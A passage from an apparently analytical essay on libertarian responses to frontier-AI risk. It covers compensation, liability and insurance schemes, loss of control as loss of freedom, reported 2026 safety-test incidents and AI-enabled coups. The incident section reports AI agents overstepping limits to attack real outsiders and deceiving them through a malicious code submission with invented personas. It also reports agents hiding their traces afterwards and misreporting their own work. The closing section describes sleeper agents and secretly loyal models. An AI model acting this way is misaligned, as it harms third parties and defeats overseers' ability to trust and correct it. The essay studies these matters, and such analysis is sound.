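The best-known libertarian treatment of this problem is in chapter 4 of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He pictures a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent, and asks why anyone should forbid crossings instead of allowing them as long as the victim is compensated afterward.

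One reason to forbid an injury, rather than allow it with compensation, is fairness. A person who pays only afterward owes just enough to leave the victim no worse off, while a person who had to ask first might have had to share the gain. Another reason is fear. A man who hears that someone collected $2,000 for a broken arm may think that person lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000," he will spend the month in dread. People whose arms are never broken get no compensation for that dread, so the whole public has an interest in forbidding the practice. Finally, no payment can make up for some injuries, so a rule that allows them only with full compensation in effect forbids them.

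Nozick did not want to forbid every crossing, though. Sometimes nobody can know in advance who the victim will be, and a ban would throw away the benefits of mines and railroads. But he could not find the point at which a risk becomes a violation. His tradition holds that stealing a penny violates a person's rights, so it has no minimum harm from which to derive a maximum risk. For any particular risky act, he listed three possibilities:

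- People may prohibit and punish the act, even if it turns out to hurt nobody.
- They may permit it as long as the person who acts compensates those who actually suffer harm.
- They may permit it as long as the person who acts compensates everyone exposed to the risk, including those who come to no harm.

Compensating only the actual victims is much cheaper to administer, but nobody can compensate the dead. For risks of death, Nozick suggested, the next best course might be to pay everyone exposed. He also saw a cheaper way to get nearly the same result. People could sell the right to any compensation due after their deaths to a firm that bought many such rights, and enjoy the money while alive. This would work for plane crashes but not for human extinction because, as with asteroid insurance, nobody would be left to pay or collect. A company that risks killing everyone can compensate its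 victims only by paying them beforehand.

Nozick also discussed the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death because each gains the same freedom in return. This argument defends driving well but is weaker for frontier AI, where a few companies endanger billions of people who impose no comparable risk on them. A developer relying on Fried would have to show that the benefits of AI reach those billions widely enough to make up for the imbalance.

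### What a forbidden developer could claim

Nozick hesitated over whether others may forbid people from taking risks when they could never pay for the harm. A free society presumes that people may act until they harm someone, but he also asked why some should "bear the costs of others' freedom". His compromise was to allow the prohibition but require those who benefit from it to compensate those who lose by it.

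His example is a driver with epilepsy, who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Taking away his license in a society built around cars puts him at a serious disadvantage, so the people who become safer should compensate him, for instance by helping with the cost of taxis. But Nozick thought nothing was owed to a man stopped from playing Russian roulette on a stranger, or to a manufacturer whose neighbors stop him from using an efficient but very dangerous process. Almost everyone drives, but hardly anyone uses that process, and a manufacturer who loses his most profitable method but keeps others is at no disadvantage compared with most people.

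Training a frontier model resembles the manufacturer's dangerous process. On Nozick's account, a government that justifiably stopped a large technology company from training one would owe it nothing for lost profits. An ordinary user is closer to the epileptic driver. If a safety rule locked some people out of AI tools that nearly everyone else used at work, perhaps because they could not pass an identity check, the rest of society would owe them a substitute. Nozick admitted that such comparisons depend on how one describes an act, since the manufacturer is also earning a living.

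Nozick's principles support stopping a single reckless AI project much more clearly than they support a quota on the number of AI laboratories. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a protective agency has only the rights that its members hand over to it. Anyone may stop a very dangerous act in self-defense, so the agency may too. But suppose that ten companies each impose a tolerable risk and only the total is dangerous. No individual has the right to pick which companies may continue, so the agency doesn't either. The companies could agree on limits among themselves, but each would do better by staying out and letting the others hold back.

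### The objection from stricter libertarians

Murray Rothbard, the economist who led the anarchist wing of American libertarianism, thought Nozick had conceded too much. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, quotes his complaint that once people may use force against others for "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit". Warren largely agrees, noting that Nozick would let the dominant agency forbid methods of private justice merely because too little is known about their reliability. That standard would let a government stop almost any new AI system.

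Warren prefers to ask whether someone has begun an aggressive act. A robber trying to enter a house has done so, but a group of known robbers meeting for pizza has not, although their meeting makes a robbery more likely. By this test, a company training a model has attacked nobody. But Warren acknowledges that the test would not obviously justify forbidding drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. People fear that advanced AI is such an experiment and might get out of hand. Warren also mentions a possible exception for imminent catastrophe and would accept killing a mad scientist to save the world. A strict libertarian who accepts that exception agrees that force is justified to stop some unfinished experiments, and disagrees with a safety advocate mainly about whether AI is one of them.

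### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the best-known application of these ideas to AI. He starts with the example of a neighbor whose factory covers a child's home in lead dust. The neighbor can pay for the damage, so a libertarian need not hire mercenaries to close the factory. If the bill is large enough, the neighbor will switch to another metal or contain the dust. Economists call this internalizing the externality.

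Some people could not pay for the damage they might cause. Suppose a hundred people each have a 1 percent chance of causing damage worth ten times their wealth. On average one of them will cause it, so if each contributes about a tenth of his wealth, the group can expect to cover the loss. Without such a pool, the victims bear whatever the person responsible cannot pay. Limited liability also leaves victims with losses, because it protects shareholders from a company's unpaid debts. Soares calls it a subsidy to risk, and describes keeping the gains from a gamble while leaving the losses to others as "theft with extra steps".

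Ordinary insurance cannot solve this problem when the risk is extinction. An insurer would sell a developer cheap cover against destroying the world because it would never have to pay a claim. Soares therefore concludes that the developer must pay everyone it endangers before anything goes wrong, which makes Nozick's payment to everyone exposed compulsory. He compares this to what a strict libertarian might charge airlines for the tiny chance that a plane will fall on his house.

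The argument supports requiring developers either to pay for the risk or to stop imposing it. Whether they could pay depends on how much they would owe.

### The judgment-proof company

Lawyers call a person judgment-proof if he cannot pay for the harm he might cause. The threat of a lawsuit deters such a person only weakly. The $5 trillion cyberattack that Ball imagined in Hyperdimensional would put Anthropic in that position. Ball took the company to be worth $800 billion, which would cover at most 16 percent of the loss. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading. At that value it could cover at most 35 percent, leaving the victims at least $3.25 trillion short.

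Suppose a safeguard would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of the attack. It would be worth $5 billion to society but only $1.75 billion to shareholders, up from $0.8 billion at the old valuation. If it costs $3 billion, the company has no financial reason to buy it, although society as a whole would gain. Even this calculation is generous, because investors would start selling as soon as they heard of such an attack, and the company would be worth much less by the time a court tried to collect.

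### Suing over near misses

Even if nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, courts can award them after a smaller accident that might have become one. Hanson proposed this in *Foom Liability*, on Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI suddenly improving itself, escaping control and killing everyone. He wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. He expects near misses to be far more common than the catastrophe because the scenario requires many things to go wrong together.

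He would make developers strictly liable, as the law does for people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers, so that they pay even if they were careful. He would require insurance, and he would set damages by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the sum owed and H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers choose M, which must be above zero, and F, which must be above one. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. Seven of the signs are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, worked across a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, underwent large changes in its values, fought its owners for control, or stole property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

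Suppose that M is $1 million, F is 3 and an accident does $10 million in harm. With no warning signs, the owner owes $11 million. Each sign triples the bill, so the owner owes $891 million with four signs and more than $72 billion with all eight. People can apply the formula without agreeing on the probability of extinction, although they would argue about it indirectly when they chose M and F. A practical difficulty has grown since Hanson wrote, because ordinary commercial systems now act as agents across a wide range of tasks. Many routine accidents could therefore show two signs, which would multiply the bill by nine.

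According to Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky commented that such a regime might help if enforced worldwide. Another response, also titled *Foom Liability*, at first saw the idea as a near total ban on human-level AI, but came to prefer it to a pause and proposed that the most ambitious laboratories insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. That requirement would matter a great deal to a startup, but it would add little to what a company worth $1.75 trillion stands to lose, because such a company can already pay $100 billion. It would still bring in an insurer with its own money at stake to examine the company's safety.

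Gabriel Weil has developed the legal side in most detail. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he explains that courts now mostly ask whether a defendant carried out an activity carelessly. In a traffic case, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether he should have made the trip at all. A developer that runs all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would fail. Weil wants strict liability for frontier AI, plus punitive damages (damages beyond the victims' own losses) when an accident reveals a risk of something much worse.

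His example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) is an AI that runs a clinical trial and tricks people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant receives a further $20 million.

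Juries would find such estimates hard to make. Weil answers that any regulator has to make them too, at least implicitly, and would have to do so before the system had failed in any informative way. Similarly, he prefers lawsuits to a tax on risk because governments can often trace an AI accident to the company responsible, but they can't measure how much danger a training run adds as they can measure a factory's carbon emissions. This also favors his scheme over apocalypse insurance, which needs the estimate in advance.

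The scheme works only if insurable accidents are frequent enough relative to catastrophes. By Weil's rule, if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. If that sum is $100 billion, Ball's $5 trillion attack requires 50 near misses per catastrophe, which is conceivable. Extinction, valued at $2,000 trillion as in the next calculation, requires 20,000. Some accidents seem likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, judged in mid-2026 that a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. But in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil conceded that companies might learn to eliminate the accidents that get them sued without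 doing much to prevent the catastrophe.

Existing law would also have to change. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and dislike awards many times larger than the harm. Weil therefore wants legislatures to act, and to require developers to carry insurance that rises with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer without an insurer or enough capital of its own could not deploy. Weil admits that this is partly regulation in advance. It gives an insurance company something close to a veto, but a rival insurer can overrule it by offering a policy.

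### A price for the world

A commenter on Soares's proposal estimated the premium by valuing the world at 20 years of its economic output. At roughly $100 trillion a year, that is $2,000 trillion. A 0.38 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of $7.6 trillion. Spread over 77 equal annual payments to the end of the century, this comes to about $100 billion a year, or some $12 per person.

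The commenter called this a vast underestimate because it leaves out the value of human life. A 0.38 percent risk spread over 77 years is about 5 in 100,000 a year. At Posner's figure of $70 a year for avoiding a 1 in 100,000 risk, each person would be entitled to about $345 a year, and Americans alone to well over $100 billion.

The 0.38 percent figure is also old. It comes from the superforecasters in a tournament that took place between June and October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The tournament's domain experts gave a median 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, against about 2 percent for the superforecasters. The institute later scored both groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about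 equally accurate, so their track record is no reason to prefer the lower figure.

In a newer survey, from February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median chance of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The same calculation with that figure gives a premium of about $6.5 trillion a year. The figure is a poor replacement for the superforecasters' median, because these people work on the problem out of worry about it and the question covered more than extinction. But it does show how much the premium depends on the choice of forecaster.

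### Objections to the bill

The most serious difficulty is the lack of an agreed probability. Within the 2022 tournament, estimates of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th. The corresponding premiums range from about $26 million a year, a small expense for a large laboratory, to $9.6 trillion. One libertarian reader complained that a lawmaker with that much discretion could punish almost any activity.

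Another reader suggested a standard from the law of self-defense. If a neighbor stacks dynamite at the edge of his land, beside your house, and starts laying a fuse, you may act once a reasonable person would think serious harm likely, but you should first show your evidence to others. This rule is workable for obvious dangers. For AI, it leads to a panel of respected inspectors whose approval a reasonable person would accept, and so to a form of regulation that a court could review.

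Another objection is that nobody could afford the insurance. Soares would reply that an activity should stop if it cannot cover its costs to others. The 0.38 percent figure covers the whole industry, so companies would share the premium, but four equally responsible companies would still each owe $1.9 trillion in total, more than Anthropic was worth in November 2026. The commenter who calculated the premium also found that anyone whose work had more than a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year. The rule could even make a project unaffordable if it had a 0.38 percent chance of ruin and a 99 percent chance of a perfect future, which is a strong reason to count benefits as well as risks.

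Some people would refuse any price. One reader said he would accept a 16 percent chance of death for $1 million today, but not for infinite money if he already had $50 million. If everyone must agree, a single such person can stop the project. Nozick would not have required everyone's agreement for small risks, because finding and bargaining with every person exposed isn't worth it. But his argument from fear favors prohibiting risks large enough to frighten people even if they will be paid, though he never said how large that is. For those risks, a person's refusal is a reason to stop the project rather than a flaw in the payment scheme.

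Libertarians also worry that people will invent externalities to control others. One reader imagined a city banning gay sex because God might send a hurricane, or banning hamburgers because of the climate. Others replied that a person can pay a carbon tax and still eat the hamburger, while the hurricane claim fails because the supposed cause does not exist. On this view, courts should decide disputes about cause and effect, and advocates of AI insurance have to accept that a court might find the evidence of extinction risk too weak.

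A developer might also offer to pay out of the wealth its AI will create, for example by promising humanity 91 percent of the universe instead of 90 and calling the extra 1 percent its premium. On paper that is worth far more than $7.6 trillion, but the company gives up nothing today and the danger stays the same. Soares accepts payment in future value only within limits. A company should get credit only for gains that a slightly later and safer competitor would not have delivered anyway, and the future is not wholly its property. A promise that pays out only if humanity survives also has the same defect as insurance against the end of the world, because it pays nothing if the harm occurs. A developer could avoid this by giving people shares they can sell now, but all of Anthropic, divided equally among eight billion people, would come to about $220 each, less than each person's $950 part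 of the $7.6 trillion.

### Why Soares still turns to states

Soares would prefer that no government collect the premium. In his ideal world, nobody would trade with developers who refused to insure. One reader asked who would stop a company that went ahead anyway, and how that enforcer would differ from a state. Soares concedes much of the point in his conclusion, writing that the world lacks the means for voluntary enforcement on this scale but does have states, which have cooperated before on nuclear weapons. He had spent years on technical research partly because he did not expect government action to work, and he turned to governments after that research failed to produce a solution. He now asks them for a coordinated global shutdown until researchers understand what they are building.

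This goes further than his principle, which requires a developer to pay or stop. A shutdown stops every developer, including any that could have paid. A libertarian can use the principle to justify a shutdown only by holding that the risk is too large for any company to cover. People who put the risk at 25 percent can reasonably say so. At a risk of 0.38 percent, the principle would let a developer continue if it paid its share of the premium.

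## Loss of control over AI as a loss of freedom

Insurance premiums and lawsuits restrain a company only while courts and governments remain in control, and some safety advocates fear a machine that would take that control from them. They forecast that companies may soon build superintelligence and may then be unable to control it. They argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence would end every human freedom at once and permanently. A small limit on AI development now, which a later government could lift, may therefore be worth the loss of liberty.

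The argument that losing control over AI means losing freedom has two versions. In the survival version, everybody dies and so loses their liberty. In the domination version, people survive but are unfree because they live under a master, even if that master is kind. The two versions need different premises and support different policies.

### The case for expecting trouble

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, is the most confident statement of the danger. Jakub Kraus reviewed it for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares set no date for superintelligence, but they expect it because some AI executives plan to build it and stand to profit, because AI could automate AI research, and because no law of physics keeps silicon minds less capable than biological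 ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence because engineers grow these systems instead of designing them line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave in a new situation. Training for success also tends to make a system act as if it had goals, as a chess program protects its queen because doing so helps it win. Those goals may not be the ones the engineers intended. Evolution, for example, favored people who survived and had children, and it produced people who crave ice cream and Doritos. If a superintelligence's goals did not include people, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fight as uneven as one between cavalry from 1825 and a modern army.

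Kraus finds this vivid but unproven. Evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and make changes, so it may be a poor guide to how hard it is to align AI, that is, to make it act reliably as its makers intend. Current AI might also help align its successors, although Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI able to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust. A hostile system would need more than intelligence to gain power. It would have to steal its own code, get into laboratories and run experiments, despite better security, monitoring software and perhaps billions of other AI agents opposing it.

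He also doubts that society would head into disaster without taking precautions. In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful rules. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the hypothesis, which he found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Less than a year after the review, AI had the ability that the story gives Sable. Unlike in the story, though, developers and governments were testing their models, and some were publishing alarming results.

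### Survival and mastery

The survival version of the argument has the advantage of needing no particular theory of freedom, since people who die lose their freedom on any theory. But it has little to do with liberty in particular. The same reasoning applies to an engineered plague, and an advocate could state it just as well in terms of the right to life. The argument also fails if an uncontrolled superintelligence would leave people alone.

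Some people expect that. A commenter on a 2016 blog post by Caplan quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thinks that very intelligent machines will mostly take an interest in one another. He observed that people are much smarter than ants but don't exterminate them, "except for the few that invade our homes". Another commenter replied that people might threaten such machines in a way that ants do not threaten people. Even if Schmidhuber is right, people would be safe only as long as they stayed out of the machines' way, and the domination version of the argument starts from that condition.

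Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that once computers got control people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if the AI treated people well. He relies on Pettit's view that even the tenant of a kind landlord is unfree. Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to take account of the interests and opinions of the people it affects. A tax law in a working democracy interferes with citizens without dominating them, because they can challenge it and remove the government that passed it.

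A kind superintelligence would fail this test, because it could interfere in any human choice and only its own goodwill would make it consider what people want. Even if it never interfered, people would be free to act only because it allowed them to. Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", by which free people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that people would instead try to please a superintelligence, as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them.

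Sparrow considers two ways people might stay free alongside a superintelligence. Engineers might build a machine that asks people what they want and then carries it out, like a civil service under an elected parliament. But a government has to listen to its citizens because they can remove it, and writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to remove it. Engineers might instead guarantee that the machine will never want to harm anyone. Sparrow answers that if it could harm people whenever it wanted to, they would still depend on what it wants. They would be free only if it were unable to act against them. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and adds that fixing its motives forever would also make any mistake about people's interests permanent.

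Sparrow's argument counts against building a safe superintelligence as much as a dangerous one. Most proposals for a pause ask developers to wait until they know how to align their systems, but on Sparrow's account even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be a master. He concludes that if research really risks producing a superintelligence, people should "think again about the wisdom of researching AI at all". A machine that people could control would avoid his objection, but whoever controlled it would become the master instead.

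Many libertarians will reject the premise because they see freedom as non-interference, and on that view a master who never interferes takes nothing away. Sparrow suspects that this view appeals to people who write about friendly AI partly because powerful companies and investors pay for their work. That may be true, but it doesn't make the view wrong. A better answer to libertarians is that many of them already reason about the state as Pettit does. Thiel fears institutions that a future tyrant could use, and critics of licensing object to officials who might one day abuse their discretion. Anyone who objects to a government's unchecked power before it is abused needs a reason to accept the same power in a machine.

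A harder objection is that many people are already dominated. A prisoner of a dictatorship might reasonably prefer a kind AI to her government, although both would dominate her. Sparrow concedes that people should perhaps agree to become AI's pets if the benefits were spectacular enough. He also says he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence is likely.

### What the tests of 2026 found

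In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that some of the agents it was testing had acted against people outside the test. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times across seven models. To see the most that the models could do, the testers had left the internet connected and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among the 43 with Mythos 5.

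In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Its staff stopped the runs within about an hour of raising the alarm, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The institute accepts some of the blame. In a number of runs, a faulty setup made it look as if there was no permitted solution, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

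In its written reasoning, the model often described the maintainer as part of the simulation, so the attack may have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, checked this by replaying the situation in a simulation without internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and broke the rules. It attacked in every replay they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

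Six of the seven models in that comparison often attacked even though they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. In runs where the models attacked, their reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems only 11 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) explains that this matters outside the laboratory because people increasingly give models long unsupervised tasks, where a model's good answers to moral questions are weak evidence of how it will behave.

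In four cases, Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had left the connection open. The company searched roughly 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe. In July it had described the incidents as mostly operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. One model stopped when it recognized that its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode. Anthropic's pre-release tests had shown no sign of misbehavior this serious.

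OpenAI confirmed in late September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*. The company had planned to launch the model in October to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two tests, one on staying within the limits of what it was authorized to do and the other on reporting what it had done. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

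These results support the premise that developers may fail to control what they build. They are also relevant to Kraus's hope that cheap software could watch for bad behavior. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught behavior like that in its incidents. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the model's surroundings as simulated.

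The results are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were still trying to solve the exercise they had been given, and the company found no goals beyond it and no attempt to evade oversight. In the British test, people could shut everything down and did, and a software maintainer stopped the worst attempt by refusing. The argument from loss of control depends on a machine that such people could not stop, and nobody has tested a machine like that.

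The trend is also unclear. When Anthropic simulated one kind of incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. That counts against the idea that control always gets worse as ability grows, but the newer models took harmful actions only after describing their surroundings, correctly in this case, as simulated. Astra's results went the other way. OpenAI's decision shows that a company can hold back a model without being legally required to. But a shelved model may stay in use inside the company, and UK AISI warns that capable agents can do harm in internal research as well as in public products.

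### Liberals who are less alarmed

Long before these tests, Yudkowsky had asked which of his premises Caplan denied. Caplan agreed that AI would not be nice automatically, and that a machine could hurt people without hating them, as a machine built to make paperclips might use their atoms for more paperclips. But he saw no reason to expect rapid gains in ability, and wrote that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars before his younger son could drive, ten years later. Those ten years have passed, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Progress has been faster than Caplan expected, but it has not been the sudden explosion that Yudkowsky thought plausible.

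Caplan also called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since it is true of every species, including humans. He thought it plausible that some AIs would be dangerous, mainly because governments would make them so on purpose, but he found this no scarier than the nasty governments that already exist. One commenter pointed out that Caplan had just agreed that a machine could be dangerous by accident. The July test is a small example of this, since nobody involved wanted a model to deceive a stranger. The comparison with governments also leaves out why tyrannies end. Dictators grow old, and they need soldiers and taxpayers who may stop obeying, whereas a superintelligence might not need either group.

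Another commenter gave each of Yudkowsky's four claims even odds, multiplied them to get about 6 percent, and concluded that there was probably nothing to worry about. Multiplying them assumes that the claims are independent, which they are not. Even a 6 percent risk is large. If a catastrophe destroys 100 units of liberty, as in the earlier invented example, removing that risk would be worth 6 units, twelve times what the light rule directly takes away.

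*Liberalism Forever* (2026), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, is the fullest liberal reply. It argues that markets under democratic government are the best way to handle even a future full of advanced AI. Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industrial capitalism pushed wages down and concentrated power, but wrongly predicted that only a radical break could avert a crisis. Property rights and elections instead produced growth and the welfare state, by steps nobody could have foreseen.

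Goldstein and Salib address two fears about AI. The first is lock-in, in which some group permanently imposes its values on the future. They object that this would require a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which has never existed, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights serve to prevent one. The second is gradual disempowerment, in which AI does most of the work, wages collapse and governments lose interest in citizens whose labor they no longer need. Goldstein and Salib expect voters to demand redistribution, and they think people who own AI and pay taxes on it could threaten to withhold those taxes, much as workers can strike. If one company owned all the AI, they argue, voters could expropriate it, though a libertarian might object to that more than to most safety rules.

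These answers work against a slow loss of influence but are much weaker against a machine that seizes power suddenly, a case the paper does not discuss. Democratic remedies work only as long as the loser obeys. A court could break up Standard Oil because the company had no army. Goldstein and Salib themselves argue that democracy's ability to correct errors becomes more valuable as lock-in becomes easier, and loss of control would be an error that nobody could correct. They propose legal rights and duties for AIs that have their own goals, so that behaving well is in the AIs' interest. This might also satisfy Pettit, provided that courts could enforce the duties against a very capable machine.

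Their criticism of long delays is stronger. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would reach safety and then spend perhaps centuries considering its values before doing anything irreversible. At 3 percent growth a year, the economy would be about 360 times larger after 200 years, so Goldstein and Salib doubt that such a pause could last without blocking even modest growth. They also ask whether it would require a ban on AI development. This is a serious problem for an indefinite halt, but much less so for a pause of a year or two.

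### What a delay costs

Even a short pause in AI research may lead to deaths. Some opponents of regulation compare a government that forbids the research to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. If the patient dies, the gunman has harmed him, and if a ban holds back cures, they argue, the government has harmed the people who die waiting. Defenders of regulation answer that stopping a scientist wrongs the scientist, but future patients have no claim on discoveries that nobody has made. They say the disease kills these patients, who could not sue the government. Opponents reply that the deaths matter whether or not anyone can sue over them.

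The distinction matters to a strict libertarian, who holds that the state may not use force against someone who violates nobody's rights. But the gunman's victim in the story is a surgeon who endangers no one. If the surgeon's equipment might blow up the hospital, the other patients could rightly demand that he stop, and the dispute would be about how likely an explosion was. Anyone who weighs consequences should count the lost lives, whatever their loss is called.

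About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is a far too generous assumption, a one-year pause would result in 60 million deaths, or 0.75 percent of eight billion people. The pause would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' old estimate of a 0.38 percent chance of extinction should oppose the pause, because even removing the entire risk would save only about 30 million lives in expectation. If AI would save 6 million people a year instead, the threshold falls to 0.075 points, and the same person might support the pause. Counting future generations would favor caution further.

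The downside of the pause also depends on what it covers. A limit on superintelligence alone would leave researchers free to use less capable systems to look for drugs. The Sanders–Casar bill, with its wider definition of superintelligence, would stop much more.

The argument depends just as much on the claim that the limit is small and reversible, because such a limit takes away little freedom. Suppose a limit takes away 1 percent of everyone's freedom for five years, so each person loses 0.05 of a free year. If a takeover would deprive the average person of 40 remaining free years, the limit is worthwhile once it lowers the chance of takeover by 0.125 percentage points. If the ratchet effect makes the limit permanent, each person loses 0.4 of a free year over those 40 years, and the limit has to lower the chance by a full percentage point. These figures are invented, but they show why anyone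 who relies on this argument should want the limit to expire on a set date unless legislators renew it.

Yudkowsky, who wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, would not accept a small limit. If the case for a ban rests on survival, the worldwide shutdown that he and Soares want could end once researchers learned to align these systems. In Sparrow's version, even a friendly superintelligence would be a master, so no discovery about alignment would be a reason to lift the ban, and its defenders have to justify a permanent sacrifice.

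## Rule by the few who control AI

An AI system that obeyed its makers perfectly could still end other people's freedom if its makers used it to rule them. Safety advocates call this danger concentration of power, in which a small group gains lasting, unchecked power over everyone else. The argument ought to persuade libertarians more easily than the one about runaway machines, because it relies mainly on the old liberal premise that people abuse power when nobody can stop them and makes no claim about what goals machines will have.

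### Why a tyrant needs other people

A ruler needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to collect taxes, and workers to produce something worth taxing. If enough of them refuse, the regime falls. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that this dependence spreads power through every society, even a dictatorship. Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers would let a ruler rule without their consent.

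Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot needs ten officers and that each has a 20 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. If machines take over the work of eight officers, the plotter needs only two people, and the chance of silence rises to 64 percent. Real officers influence one another, so a few refusals can spread and a few early successes can persuade waverers to join, but a plotter who needs fewer people still faces fewer possible informers.

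### Three routes to a coup

Forethought considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It wrote in April 2025 that these abilities were far beyond those of existing systems, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. It sees heads of state, military officials and the executives of leading AI companies as the people most likely to use such AI to seize power.

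The most visible route to such rule is AI that openly obeys one leader. In one of Forethought's examples, an army facing a rival power hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the engineers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first. When his orders break the law, the robots will sometimes obey him. He could stage a coup without automating the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

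A plotter could also hide the loyalty. Suppose the head of an AI company replaces most of his engineers with obedient AI systems. He tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes that loyalty to the next until the army buys one of the models. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. Forethought considered AI deception in 2025 basic and easy to discover. It expects hidden loyalties to become much harder to find, especially if the company has stronger AI than the auditors inspecting its products have.

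The third route is exclusive access. If only a few people can use the strongest systems, they could hack the army's machines or design new weapons without employing anyone who might expose them. Forethought expects access to narrow because training costs keep rising, a company whose AI speeds up its own research may pull ahead of its rivals, and companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. A lead of a few months matters little in an ordinary market, but it could matter a great deal if AI were improving itself quickly.

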